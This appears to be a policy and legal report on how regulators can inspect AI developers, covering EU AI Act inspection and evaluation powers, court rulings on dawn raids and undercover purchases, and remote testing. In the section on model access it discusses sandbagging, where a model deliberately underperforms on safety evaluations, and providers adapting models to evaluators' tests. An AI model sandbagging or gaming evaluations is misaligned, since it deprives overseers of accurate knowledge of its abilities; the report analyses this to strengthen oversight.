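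National authorities can also inspect a high-risk system before it goes on sale. A provider may test such a system on real people for up to six months, with a possible extension of six more, under a plan that it submits to the authority for approval. Article 60(6), reproduced by Osborne Clarke, requires member states to let authorities inspect these tests without notice, on site or remotely. A surprise visit works well here because the authority already knows from the plan what the provider promised. If a recruitment tool is on trial at an employer's office, inspectors can check whether applicants consented and whether recruiters can disregard the tool's scores.

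### The search of X's offices in Paris

The best-known visit to a company over AI took place under criminal law. In January 2025, Paris prosecutors opened an inquiry into X, Elon Musk's social media platform, after complaints from a member of parliament and a cybersecurity director at a public agency, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercrime Unit of Paris Prosecutors Raid Elon Musk’s X Offices in France*. The inquiry first concerned X's algorithm and the suspected fraudulent extraction of data.

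The prosecutors later extended their investigation to Grok, the chatbot on X. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France*, they extended it first in November 2025, over statements by Grok denying the Holocaust, and again in January 2026, over sexual deepfakes of women and minors. On 3 February 2026, the prosecutors' cybercrime unit searched X's Paris office with the French gendarmerie and Europol, the EU's police agency.

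The prosecutors also summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews. They said the interviews would let the managers explain their position and any "compliance measures envisaged", according to SiliconANGLE's *X’s Paris HQ raided by French cybercrime officers over Grok chatbot* (2026). Neither attended on 20 April. In May the prosecutors passed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies, including X and the AI developer xAI, under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

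It is hard to tell how much the search contributed. Neither Reuters in May nor *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026) in August mentions any evidence from the office. Noude reports that on 17 March, six weeks after the search, the prosecutor leading the case sent two reports to US authorities, one to the stock market regulator about possible market manipulation. The reports may have drawn on material from the office, but Noude does not say that they did.

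X called the case politicised and accused the prosecutors of trying to pressure its senior management, in a statement quoted in The Express Tribune's *French police raid X offices, summon Musk in widening probe* (2026). The objection makes more sense if the Paris office had little to do with building Grok. But prosecutors investigating complicity also need to know what managers had heard about the images and how they responded. A local office could well have those records.

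The AI Act's own ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes now applies too. The AI Office appears to supervise Grok, because xAI developed both Grok and the model behind it. The Office could now inspect xAI's EU premises on a similar suspicion, but it could only fine the company, not prosecute its managers.

### The inspection at Meta in Italy

The Italian case was a competition inspection. In March 2025 Meta built its assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp without users asking for it. The Italian Competition Authority suspected Meta of abusing a dominant position, which Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids. The authority opened a case on 22 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italy*. A week later, its officials inspected Facebook Italy, Meta's Italian subsidiary, with a special unit of the financial police. The Italian Competition Authority (2025)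 announced both the investigation and the inspection the next day.

On 24 December the authority announced interim measures, which are temporary orders to prevent harm while a case continues. They concerned new terms that shut rival chatbots out of WhatsApp, which Meta had introduced on 15 October, rather than the assistant's place in the app. Italian Competition Authority's *Meta AI* (2025) explains that the authority widened the case in November to include these terms and then ordered Meta to suspend them. Inspectors could at most have found plans for the terms in July. Meta had to show the terms to its business customers, so the authority could probably have acted on them without visiting.

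The Italian authority never ruled on the original suspicion. It lost jurisdiction in April 2026, when the Commission extended its own case against Meta to Italy, according to *Meta*, a June 2026 report by Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access for rival assistants, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported. The Commission relied on evidence that did not depend on a search of an office in Italy: Meta's market position, its contract terms and the fee it had begun charging rivals in March.

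### Fines for obstruction

In 2023 European Commission inspectors visited International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF), which makes scents and flavourings. A senior employee deliberately deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor, and in June 2024 the Commission fined the company €15.9 million (European Commission, *Questions and answers on the Commission's decision to fine IFF*, 2024). The employee already knew about the inspection, and IFF later helped recover the messages (*EU fines fragrance firm 15.9M euros for ‘deleting WhatsApp messages’*). The fine was 0.15% of turnover, compared with a maximum of 1%, which would have been about €106 million.

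Clifford Chance's *Deleting compromising WhatsApp messages during an antitrust inspection* (2024) describes similar national cases. The Dutch authority fined a company €1.89 million because employees left WhatsApp groups and deleted conversations during an inspection, and the Polish authority imposed fines of €2.4 million for deleted messages in 2023. The Commission's note warns that deleting messages through negligence can also count as obstruction.

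The AI Act allows larger fines. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75c*, a company that fails to comply with an inspection measure faces the same fines as for most breaches of the Act. agentliability-eu.pages.dev's *EU AI Act Article 99* gives the maximum as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for incorrect or misleading information is €7.5 million or 1%. If a company refuses to admit officials or answer their questions properly, the Office can also impose the same daily penalty as for ignoring a binding information request. If a company obstructs a visit, national authorities must help the Office and can call in the police.

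These fines give a company less reason to delete evidence than competition law does. In competition law, obstruction costs at most 1% of turnover but a cartel can cost 10%, so deletion may look cheaper. Under the AI Act, the maximum fine for hiding most breaches is the same as for the breach itself. The exception is a banned practice such as emotion recognition at work, for which the maximum is 7%. The seller of the video-interview tool might therefore still gain by deleting the tool's enthusiasm scores, if nobody could recover them.

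Article 75a does not expressly forbid deleting files during an inspection, so a company that deleted files might argue that it had broken no order. The Office could prevent that argument by serving a retention order with the inspection decision.

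## What limits does the law put on surprise entry and covert purchases?

Courts in Europe and the United States have ruled for decades on when officials may enter a business without warning, mostly in cases about price-fixing, fire safety and stolen cars. How these rulings would apply to an AI developer is partly uncertain. European courts tend to accept a search without a judge's prior approval if a judge can review it fully afterwards. US courts usually require a warrant first, but they grant one on weaker grounds than a criminal search would need.

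### How offices gained privacy protection in Europe

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects a person's home and correspondence. In *Hoechst v Commission* (1989), a German chemical company that had refused to admit competition inspectors argued that the article also covered its offices. The EU's Court of Justice disagreed because it read the article as protecting individuals' personal freedom. It did recognise a weaker safeguard, under which officials need a legal basis to intervene in the private activities of a person or company and must not act arbitrarily or disproportionately.

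In *Colas Est v France* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU body, held that a company's offices can count as its "home" under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Without a judge's approval, French officials had raided 56 companies at the same time in 1985 and taken several thousand documents. The court found that France had violated Article 8, but added that officials may have more freedom to interfere with business premises than with a private house.

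### Full review afterwards can replace a warrant

Czech competition officials inspected Delta Pekárny, a bakery company, in November 2003. According to Gibson Dunn (2014), their internal authorisation referred to the statute only in general terms. The authority fined the company for not cooperating fully, and the company lost every appeal in the Czech courts. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights found a breach of Article 8. The court built on *Colas Est* and reasoned that a country that does not require court approval before an inspection must have stronger court control afterwards, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *No more dawn raids in the Czech Republic* (2014). The Czech courts had reviewed the fine but had never considered whether the inspection was necessary.

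The Czech authority suspended its raids and then resumed them in March 2015 without any change in the law, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition on Dawn Raids in the Czech Republic has Ended*. No new statute was needed if the courts were willing to review inspections more thoroughly.

In *Case of BRD* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a competition inspection carried out without a warrant because the Romanian courts had later examined whether it was necessary and proportionate. After media reports of a secret agreement between banks, inspectors had arrived at the headquarters of the bank BRD within a day of opening their investigation. Their internal report had not named any bank. They copied 32 emails during the visit. The court did not accept criminal investigators' seizure of two computers from the same bank, because no court had seriously examined it. The review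 of the competition inspection ended in April 2013, four and a half years after the visit, and the competition authority dropped its case against the bank the next month.

The Court of Justice takes the same approach to the European Commission's own inspections. In *Deutsche Bahn v Commission* (2015), it held that the Commission needs no prior warrant under EU law because the EU courts can fully review an inspection decision, on both law and fact.

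In July 2026, the court extended this reasoning to email in a Portuguese case. A competition authority may seize business emails without a court's prior authorisation if national law strictly limits its powers and provides effective review afterwards (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Inspections by a competition authority*, 2026). Phones may be different, because in *Landeck* (2024) the same court required prior approval by a court or an independent body before police could read the data on a suspect's phone, except in urgent cases. According to the law firm VBB (2025), the court's adviser in the Portuguese case reconciled the two lines of case law by treating competition inspections separately from criminal investigations. An engineer's own phone, used for both work and private messages, falls somewhere between business emails and a suspect's phone, and inspectors would be safer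 getting a judge's approval before copying it.

National authorities that supervise AI systems can therefore probably enter without a warrant where their own law allows it, as long as a court can later decide whether the entry was necessary. The European Union's 2019 product regulation expressly provides for unannounced inspections. Article 18 of the regulation gives a company at least ten working days to comment before an authority takes a "measure, decision or order", unless urgency makes that impossible. This presumably applies to corrective steps such as a recall and not to inspection orders, because otherwise few visits could be unannounced.

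### Real grounds for suspicion

In February 2017 the Commission ordered inspections at several French supermarket groups, including Les Mousquetaires, and copied the contents of their computers. Its suspicions rested mainly on interviews with suppliers, which it had not recorded. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court sets aside in part the judgments of the General Court* (2023), the Commission had a duty to record them even though it had not yet opened a formal investigation. Without the interviews, the inspection decisions lacked "sufficiently serious indicia" (solid enough signs of a breach), and the court annulled them six years after the visits.

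The EU courts also check how far back the evidence reaches. In July 2025 the General Court, which hears such cases first, partly annulled a decision to inspect the tyre maker Michelin over suspected price-fixing. It found no serious signs of wrongdoing for the period before 16 January 2019, and European Rubber Journal's *Michelin wins partial EU court victory in anti-trust case* (2025) reports that the Commission cannot use evidence it seized about that period. Mondaq's *Fishing expedition or legitimate dawn raid* concludes that the Commission must have specific signs of wrongdoing for each period it wants to investigate. The Commission can meet this standard, and Clifford Chance's *The EU General Court Clarifies Scope of European Commission Dawn Raid Powers* (2025) notes that the court upheld in full the decision to inspect Symrise, a fragrance company.

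Under these rulings, a customer's complaint about the current version of a hiring tool might not justify searching the records of versions from three years earlier. If the complaint came by telephone, officials should record the call, because a court would struggle to assess a suspicion that nobody wrote down. The duty to record interviews comes from competition law, and Article 75a contains no such rule for conversations before a visit.

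It is less clear whether the AI Office needs any suspicion before it inspects. It needs suspicion to open an investigation, but it may inspect before opening one, and Article 75a(4), in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires only that inspections be "necessary" for its tasks. Product authorities have always made routine checks without needing to suspect a particular product. But reading a company's emails is much more like a competition raid than a routine product check. Protection against arbitrary intervention is a general principle of EU law, so the EU courts would probably require real grounds for such a search even though Article 75a(4) does not.

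### Searching beyond the stated subject

*Deutsche Bahn* also concerned what inspectors look for once inside. The Commission had ordered an inspection of the German railway company over the price of electricity for trains. Before the visit, it told its inspectors about a separate complaint against a Deutsche Bahn subsidiary that ran freight terminals. They found documents about the terminals, and the Commission used them to order two further inspections. The Court of Justice annulled both of those decisions because the briefing had prompted the inspectors to look for evidence outside the first inspection's stated subject.

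Under *Dow Benelux v Commission* (1989), if officials come across documents by chance that raise a new suspicion, the Commission can't use them directly as evidence of it, but may open a new inquiry to verify or complete what it learned.

This is a serious obstacle to using a chatbot inspection to collect evidence about the underlying general-purpose model, for which the AI Office has no power of entry. If the Office instructed officials in its briefing notes to look for the model's safety tests, a court could well exclude what they found. But if the officials found a worrying test report by chance while checking the chatbot, the Office could probably rely on it to justify a formal information request to the model's developer under Article 91.

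### What a national judge may check under Article 75a

Where national law requires a judge's approval for a visit, the AI Office must apply for it, and it may also apply as a precaution in case the company resists. The judge must promptly check that the planned coercion is "neither arbitrary nor excessive". To do so, the judge may ask the Office why it suspects a breach, how serious the breach would be and how the company is involved. The judge may not demand the Office's case file or review whether the inspection is necessary. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can review the legality of the decision to inspect.

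This division of labour goes back to *Hoechst*, and the Court of Justice refined it in *Roquette Frères* (2002) after *Colas Est*. In the video-interview case, a national judge could ask what the former customer reported and could object to a planned search of the offices of a team unconnected with the tool. If the company argued that a letter would have produced the same documents, the judge could not rule on that argument, because it concerns whether the inspection was necessary.

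The arrangement seems compatible with *Delta Pekárny*, because a court eventually examines necessity. Its weakness is that a legal challenge doesn't normally suspend an EU decision, so the inspectors will usually have finished long before the judgment. If the company wins, its main remedy is that the Office can't use the evidence. That matters a lot to a company facing a fine, but does little for one that mainly wanted to keep officials from seeing its unreleased plans.

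### The Nuctech case and data held abroad

The EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation lets the Commission investigate companies that may have received market-distorting support from non-EU governments. In April 2024, Commission inspectors spent four days at the Polish and Dutch subsidiaries of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. They asked for the mailboxes of several employees. The subsidiaries replied that these employees were Chinese citizens and that their mail was on the parent company's servers in China. When the Commission told the subsidiaries to preserve the mailboxes and hand them over, the subsidiaries went to court.

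In *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (August 2024), the president of the EU General Court refused to suspend the inspection decision. He reasoned that the Commission may request information held outside the Union to assess conduct with substantial effects inside it, because companies could otherwise defeat investigations by storing their data abroad. The subsidiaries had not explained why they couldn't reach the mailboxes, for example from laptops connected to the Chinese servers. They also had not shown that Chinese criminal law applied to the data or that they had asked the Chinese authorities for permission. The Court of Justice refused interim relief too, in March 2025, mainly because the companies had not proved that they would suffer irreparable harm.

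These were provisional rulings. The main hearing took place on 14 April 2026. According to VBB's *EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation (FSR)* (2026), an account by Nuctech's own lawyers, the main issue was whether 21 archived mailboxes in China were "accessible to the entity subject to the inspection", as the regulation requires. *EU court questions Nuctech's 'accessibility' of Chinese information in FSR raid* (Crofts, 2026) reports that Nuctech said it had handed over information "under duress", and that the judges asked whether its IT set-up might undermine enforcement. The judges also considered whether a company can challenge such follow-up demands at all (Crofts, *Nuctech's IT choices in focus as EU judges weigh demands*, 2026). If it can't, it may have to refuse and risk a fine before any court examines the demand. The General Court had not ruled by mid-June, when Simmons & Simmons' *FSR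 and Nuctech* (2026) predicted that the judgment would affect similar powers in other fields, possibly including AI.

On 15 May 2026 China's Ministry of Justice declared the EU's cross-border measures in the case unlawful and forbade any organisation or individual to carry them out or help with them. In August it issued a second such order, over the Commission's demands for information from Chinese banks in an investigation of the online retailer JD.com, as Xinhua's *China voices opposition to EU's abuse of foreign subsidies rules* (2026) reports. A Chinese AI developer could receive a similar order and would then have to choose between penalties in China and fines in the EU. The president of the General Court has already said that EU law, not Chinese law, determines whether the Commission's demands are valid.

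A Nuctech employee in Warsaw presumably read his own email every day, but a salesperson in the Dublin office of a US developer has probably never had access to the model weights, for a good security reason. The subsidiary could therefore give the explanation that Nuctech's subsidiaries failed to give. Article 75a doesn't contain the words "accessible to the entity", so the AI Office might argue that its power is broader, but a broader power would still not give the salesperson access to the weights. The order might even encourage companies to separate their data more strictly, and a commentary published by NYU mentions such "siloing".

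An evaluation under Article 92 therefore remains the better way to get access to a general-purpose model's weights held outside the Union. So far, *Nuctech* helps the Commission obtain internal test reports and messages that European staff can open from their desks.

### The warrant rule in the United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and sets conditions for warrants. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), a San Francisco tenant had refused to let housing inspectors in without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that he had a right to insist on one, even though the inspectors were not looking for evidence of a crime. In *See v. City of Seattle*, decided the same day, a man had refused to let a fire inspector into his locked warehouse, and the Court applied the same rule to the parts of business premises that are closed to the public.

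*Camara* made inspection warrants much easier to get than criminal ones. An agency can rely on reasonable general standards, such as the time since the last inspection or the type of building, even if it has no evidence against the particular building.

In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), a workplace safety inspector asked to see the working areas of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm. The statute allowed inspections without a warrant, and the government argued that a warrant requirement would destroy surprise. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, saying that most businesses would consent anyway and that a judge can issue a warrant without telling the company. The agency could base its application on a neutral plan for choosing workplaces.

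If Congress gave a federal agency power to inspect AI developers, *Barlow's* would therefore allow surprise inspections. The agency could plan to visit every developer above a certain size once every two years, take the plan to a judge and arrive with a warrant the next morning. US law gives regulators more freedom here than EU competition law, under which the Commission could not search a company's files on the basis of a neutral plan alone.

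### Would AI developers count as a closely regulated industry?

Some US businesses can't insist on a warrant. *New York v. Burger* (1987) concerned a Brooklyn junkyard that dismantled cars. Police asked for its licence and its record of vehicles, learned that it had neither, searched the yard and found stolen cars. The Supreme Court upheld the search because the industry was closely regulated, so its owners had little expectation of privacy. Even in such an industry, an inspection without a warrant is lawful only under three conditions:

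1. The government has a substantial interest in the regulation.
2. Inspections without a warrant are necessary to make it work.
3. The statute is an adequate substitute for a warrant. It must tell owners that inspections will happen and what they may cover, and it must limit the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) narrowed the exception for closely regulated industries. A city ordinance required hotels to show police their guest registers on demand. The Supreme Court said it had treated only four industries as closely regulated: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. It excluded hotels because running one poses no clear and significant risk to the public and because hotels face much the same rules as many other businesses.

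The best precedent for including AI developers is *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the mining case. The Supreme Court said that an industry need not have a long history of regulation, since otherwise new and dangerous industries, such as nuclear power, could never qualify. A developer whose models can help people break into computer networks seems closer to a nuclear operator than to a hotel. If Congress required such developers to hold a licence, keep specified records and accept regular inspections, they would enter the business knowing those terms, as gun dealers do.

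The argument against is stronger for now. No comprehensive federal scheme governs AI developers, and the ordinary rules on consumer protection and discrimination apply to nearly every business. The term "AI developer" is also very broad, and could cover both a company training the most capable models and a two-person firm that sorts CVs. A court that had just excluded hotels would be unlikely to put the two-person firm in the same group as a coal mine. Even under a licensing law, the government would struggle to show that warrantless entry is necessary, because judges can issue warrants in secret. A power to enter any premises a company uses for its business, like the one in the EU's 2019 regulation, would probably also give inspectors too much discretion to pass the *Burger* test.

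Courts might uphold a narrow statute covering only licensed developers of the most capable models, but the agency would gain little beyond not having to seek a judge's approval.

*Patel* also requires that a business outside the exception be able to ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand for records before facing a penalty for refusing. If an officer reasonably suspects that a hotel will tamper with its register in the meantime, the officer may guard the register until the hearing. An officer can't physically guard logs on a remote server, so an AI regulator would need a preservation order or a warrant to copy the logs at once.

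### Buying under a false name

In *Maryland v. Macon* (1985), a plain-clothes detective walked into an adult bookshop, looked around and bought two magazines with a marked banknote. The Supreme Court held that this was neither a search nor a seizure, so the detective needed no warrant. The shop had invited the public in, so looking at what it displayed did not invade anyone's privacy, and the clerk had sold the magazines willingly.

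The reasoning also applies to an API account that anyone can open. The developer sells answers, and an official who buys them receives what any other customer would. Using a false name probably makes no difference. In *Lewis v. United States* (1966), a drug seller invited an undercover agent into his home to do business after the agent lied about who he was. The Supreme Court found no violation, because the agent saw and took only what the seller had offered him. By the same logic, a regulator could probably pose as an employer to buy a hiring tool that is sold only under contract, although the vendor chooses its customers more carefully than a bookshop does.

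*Gouled v. United States* (1921) limits what officials can do once they have got in by deception. An acquaintance of a businessman, working for the government, pretended to make a friendly visit and secretly took papers from his office. That was an unlawful search, even though he had got in without force. An official who used a purchased account to break through an AI system's access controls and copy the weights, or to read other customers' data, would be in a similar position. Cases in between are harder, such as when an official coaxes a chatbot into revealing its hidden instructions. The company will argue that it never offered the instructions for sale, and the government will reply that a paying customer got them by asking.

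A company's terms of service may forbid false identities or systematic testing. The company could close the account of an official who breaches them, but the breach would not by itself turn a purchase into a search under the Fourth Amendment. The main federal law against hacking exempts lawfully authorised investigations by law enforcement agencies. A civil regulator might not count as one, so a statute on AI inspections should settle whether the exemption applies.

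In the EU, Article 14(4)(j) of the 2019 regulation expressly provides for officials to obtain samples under a cover identity. National law may add conditions, and officials must not provoke the breach they are investigating. In *Teixeira de Castro v Portugal* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights found a trial unfair because undercover police had incited a man with no known history of drug dealing to supply heroin. The court has also applied the fair-trial rules for criminal charges to heavy regulatory fines. A regulator posing as an employer could therefore ask which filters a hiring tool offers. But if it asked the vendor to build a filter against older applicants and then fined the vendor for agreeing, the fine would probably be overturned on appeal.

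## How can an AI system be inspected from a distance?

Article 74(5) of the AI Act lets national authorities inspect AI systems remotely, but it does not explain what officials may do once they are connected. Regulators use the term "remote inspection" for three different activities. Officials can use a public service as any customer would, watch over a video link while the company demonstrates its system, or get access to the company's internal systems and run their own tests there.

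### Using the service like any customer

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, carries out many of its checks remotely. In an online check, its officials examine data that anyone can reach on the internet, including data that a company or someone else has exposed by mistake. They may use an assumed identity. The CNIL carried out 323 checks in 2025, according to its *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026): 165 on site, 126 online, 27 by written questionnaire and 5 by summoning company representatives to its offices. It can combine these methods in one case. The figures cover every use of personal data, so most of the checks probably had nothing to do with AI.

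Online checks work well when the breach happens on the user's screen. In August 2023, the CNIL checked shein.com and found that the online shop placed some trackers without visitors' consent and did not respect their choices. It also examined Gmail and the steps for opening a Google account, and found adverts in the form of emails. In September 2025 it fined Shein's Irish subsidiary €150 million and Google €325 million. An official could have seen these faults with a browser and an email account, although the Shein fine came two years after the check. Such checks are also easy to repeat. When the CNIL rechecked websites it had ordered to fix their connection security, about 90% had complied.

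The CNIL should soon supervise some high-risk AI systems, including in employment, according to its *Annual report* (2026). An official could then apply for a job under an invented name and see what applicants are told about how a video-interview tool will assess them. The official would not see the score, which the tool shows only to the employer.

A consumer law of March 2014 gave the CNIL the power to use a false identity. When parliament revised the data protection law in 2018, it adopted *Amendement No CL61 (Rect)* (Gosselin, 2018), which limited the power to online operations. A CNIL official can therefore open an account under a false name, but probably can't use this power to pose as an employer at a vendor's sales meeting.

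Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, is more open about who it is. It visits social media and search services to see how they protect users and to verify what companies have told it in reply to formal requests. It sets up any accounts it needs with an Ofcom email address and follows the service's terms where practicable (Ofcom, 2025). This avoids arguments about deception, but a company could recognise the regulator's accounts by their address and treat them differently.

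### Watching the company run a test

An inspector with only a user account can see what an algorithm recommends but not how it chooses. The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* lets Ofcom require a company to show an authorised person, remotely and in real time, how its systems and algorithms operate. Ofcom can also require the company to run a test while that person watches. The Act mainly covers search engines and services on which users share content, so it applies to only some AI systems.

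Suppose Ofcom suspects that a video app recommends self-harm videos to 13-year-olds. Under its *Online Safety Information Gathering Guidance*, Ofcom would normally send the company a draft notice describing the test it wants to watch and invite comments. The final notice must give at least seven days' warning. One of the company's engineers then runs the test, usually on a separate test server, and shares the screen on a video call. The Ofcom official can talk to the engineer but can't operate the system. The company would probably have to send the results in writing, usually as totals and averages.

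Ofcom keeps some control through the test data. It can describe the accounts or videos that the company must use, or supply its own set, which it may protect with a password. If the company gets the password only when the test starts, it has little chance to adjust its algorithm to those videos. Ofcom can also order the same test again later to see whether a fix worked. If Ofcom fears that a company will destroy documents, it can skip the draft notice, but it must still give the seven days' warning.

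A company that knowingly gives false information in response to a notice commits a crime. Ofcom can require the company to name a senior manager, who also commits a crime if they fail to take all reasonable steps to prevent the offence. Rigging a demonstration could therefore have serious consequences, but only if somebody detects it.

The main advantage of this power is that Ofcom can send a remote viewing notice to a company with no UK premises. When Ofcom audits a company or inspects its premises without a warrant, it can watch tests only on equipment in the UK. Remote viewing would be useful to any regulator whose most important AI developers are in California. Ofcom expects to use the power mostly in serious or complex cases.

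### Remote assessments by the US Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began assessing companies remotely when the COVID-19 pandemic restricted travel. It has continued because it regards remote assessments as a valuable complement to visits, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Remote Regulatory Assessments* (2025). Its methods resemble Ofcom's. They include requests for records, live video of a company's operations, conference calls and screen sharing, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Releases Final Guidance for Remote Regulatory Assessments*.

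In June 2025 the FDA finalised its guidance, *Conducting Remote Regulatory Assessments Questions and Answers*. *Final FDA Guidance on Remote Regulatory Assessments* explains that the new version separates mandatory requests more clearly from voluntary ones and takes account of a 2022 law that covers makers of medical devices. According to an article on Mondaq, a company must take part when the FDA acts under one of its legal powers but may otherwise decline. If an AI regulator relied on voluntary demonstrations, the companies with most to hide could decline, as they could with the UK data protection regulator's recruitment audits.

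*FDA answers Questions on Remote Regulatory Assessments* reports that remote assessments have led the FDA to take regulatory action, inspect sites and plan later inspections. This is reasonable evidence that they help the agency decide where to send inspectors, but it doesn't show how much inspectors would have found if they had visited instead.

An AI system is easier to inspect remotely than a drug factory. Video of a factory shows only what somebody points the camera at, and a chemist in Maryland can't swab a machine in India. An AI company can give officials the software itself over a remote connection.

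### Access to a general-purpose model

The European Commission can demand this kind of access when it evaluates a general-purpose AI model under Article 92 of the AI Act. The implementing regulation that sets out the details entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The regulation covers only models, so a national authority inspecting a hiring tool can't rely on it.

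Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline for giving access, and the possible fines for refusing. Article 2 of the implementing regulation also requires the European Commission to specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions.

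The decision can also set minimum technical standards, including for speed. Evaluators often need a very large number of answers, and at ten a minute, 100,000 would take about a week. The provider must also avoid technical or other constraints that would "materially impede" the evaluation, which would presumably rule out a low cap on queries.

Article 2 lists several kinds of access without defining them or saying which should come first. Suppose the AI Office doubts a developer's claim that its model can't plan a break-in to a computer network. Each kind would let an evaluator test something different:

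| Access | What an evaluator could do |
|---|---|
| API | Send many requests for help with a break-in and measure how often the model gives useful answers |
| Internal access | Use tools and model versions that customers don't get, possibly including one without safeguards |
| Source code | Read how the software filters requests and answers, and whether it sends some users to a different version |
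| Weights | Run the model on separate computers, train it further to bring out abilities that its safety training suppresses, and study its internal calculations |
| Hosting infrastructure | Check which version customers are using and how well the company protects it from theft |
| System state | Pause the model during a task, read the text and internal values it is working with, then change them and see how its behaviour changes |

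The Commission may also ask for every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, and it may ask for more, because the regulation describes the possible access as "not limited to" those levels.

An evaluator may be able to prove that a model is dangerous through an API alone, for example if the model plans a working break-in. A failed attempt proves much less, because the model may have the ability and not show it. Evaluators call it "sandbagging" when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

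This has already limited outside testing. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, cites an evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model by METR, an organisation that tests advanced models. METR warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning deliberate underperformance, and that it lacked information needed to interpret the results. Uuk works on EU policy for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI. He concludes that METR could not have detected sandbagging without seeing the model's internal reasoning. Deeper access would have helped but not guaranteed detection. In the experiments by Goyal and colleagues described earlier, auditors with access to a language model's internals still missed many false answers of kinds they had not trained on.

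Safeguards can hide abilities as well. A model that refuses to plan a break-in may readily plan one once somebody removes its safety training. Uuk therefore wanted the regulation to give evaluators the model both with and without safeguards. The final text doesn't mention versions without safeguards, but the Commission could argue that a safety filter is a constraint that impedes evaluation of the model's underlying abilities. Evaluators who had the weights could also try to remove the safeguards themselves.

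The regulation sets no minimum length for an evaluation, although Uuk asked for periods that match the model's complexity and risk. The time limit in the Commission's decision is the provider's deadline for giving access. The provider can ask for an extension before that deadline, and the Commission must consider whether the delay would harm the investigation.

### Who may record the tests?

The Commission may require the provider to disable any logging of the Commission's access to the model. Uuk supports this because a provider that could follow the tests might adapt the model to them. For example, if the logs showed a series of questions about breaking into hospital networks, engineers could add a filter for that subject before the evaluators finished.

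CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association of computer, communications and internet companies, objected to the rule. Providers of the most capable models have a legal duty to protect them against cyberattacks, and they need access logs to do so. If a model's weights leaked a month after an evaluation, a provider without logs would struggle to find out whether the leak came from an evaluator's account, and the Commission would find it harder to clear its own staff.

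Both concerns seem well founded. As a compromise, CCIA Europe suggested that evaluators work in a controlled environment that keeps its logs but protects the confidentiality of the tests. The regulation leaves room for this, because the Commission can have logging disabled only "to the extent necessary" to protect the evaluation. The Commission could, for instance, let the provider record when evaluators connect and how much data they download, but not what they ask the model. Officials working remotely would still have to trust that the provider had turned the other logs off.

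### Objections to the draft and changes in the final text

The Commission published a draft of the regulation in March 2026. PPC Land (2026) reports that AI & Partners, a business association in the Netherlands, criticised the phrase "all levels of access granted to employees" for setting a standard that varied from provider to provider. If one developer let hundreds of engineers copy the weights and another let nobody, officials could demand more access from the first, even if both models posed the same risk. AI & Partners proposed limiting access to what was "necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives".

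CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to follow a fixed order, using documents first, then an API, and asking for deeper access only as a last resort. This order would resemble the AI Act's rule on the source code of high-risk systems.

The final text requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". This mostly resolves the complaint about inconsistency, because the purpose of the evaluation now matters more than the provider's internal rules. But "appropriate" is a looser test than "necessary", and the Commission did not adopt the fixed order. It also made employee-level access an example rather than an upper limit, the opposite of what the industry wanted. This seems sensible for a regulator that needs to test for sandbagging, since it could otherwise waste weeks on API tests that everyone expected to be inconclusive.

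AI & Partners also complained that a provider had no way to contest the terms of access before complying. The final text doesn't add one. A provider can ask for more time, and it can presumably challenge the decision in the EU courts, but as with inspections, the judgment would probably come after the evaluators had finished. This is a serious weakness for providers, because the evaluators would still know how the model works even if a court excluded the evidence.

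Some smaller changes favour providers. The draft let the Commission order a provider to "disable and remove" logging measures, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The final text mentions only disabling them, so the provider can presumably switch them back on afterwards. CCIA Europe had complained that providers could not suggest secure ways to share live data through an API. The Commission still decides how providers must share it, but the final text lets it first invite them to propose other methods.

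### The independent experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list or through a procurement procedure, or appoint members of the AI Act's scientific panel directly. When it assesses their independence, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources they share with a provider, and any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months, but such ties do not automatically disqualify an expert.

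Uuk considered the draft's rules weaker than those in comparable fields. The European Medicines Agency, for example, bars experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. But few people know how to evaluate the most capable models, and many of them work for the companies that make them. Uuk therefore proposed letting people move straight from a developer to evaluation work until August 2028, with stricter rules afterwards. He also wanted a 12-month ban on experts joining a developer after an appointment, to give them less reason to please a future employer. The final regulation requires a declaration of interests, as Uuk recommended, but contains no such ban.

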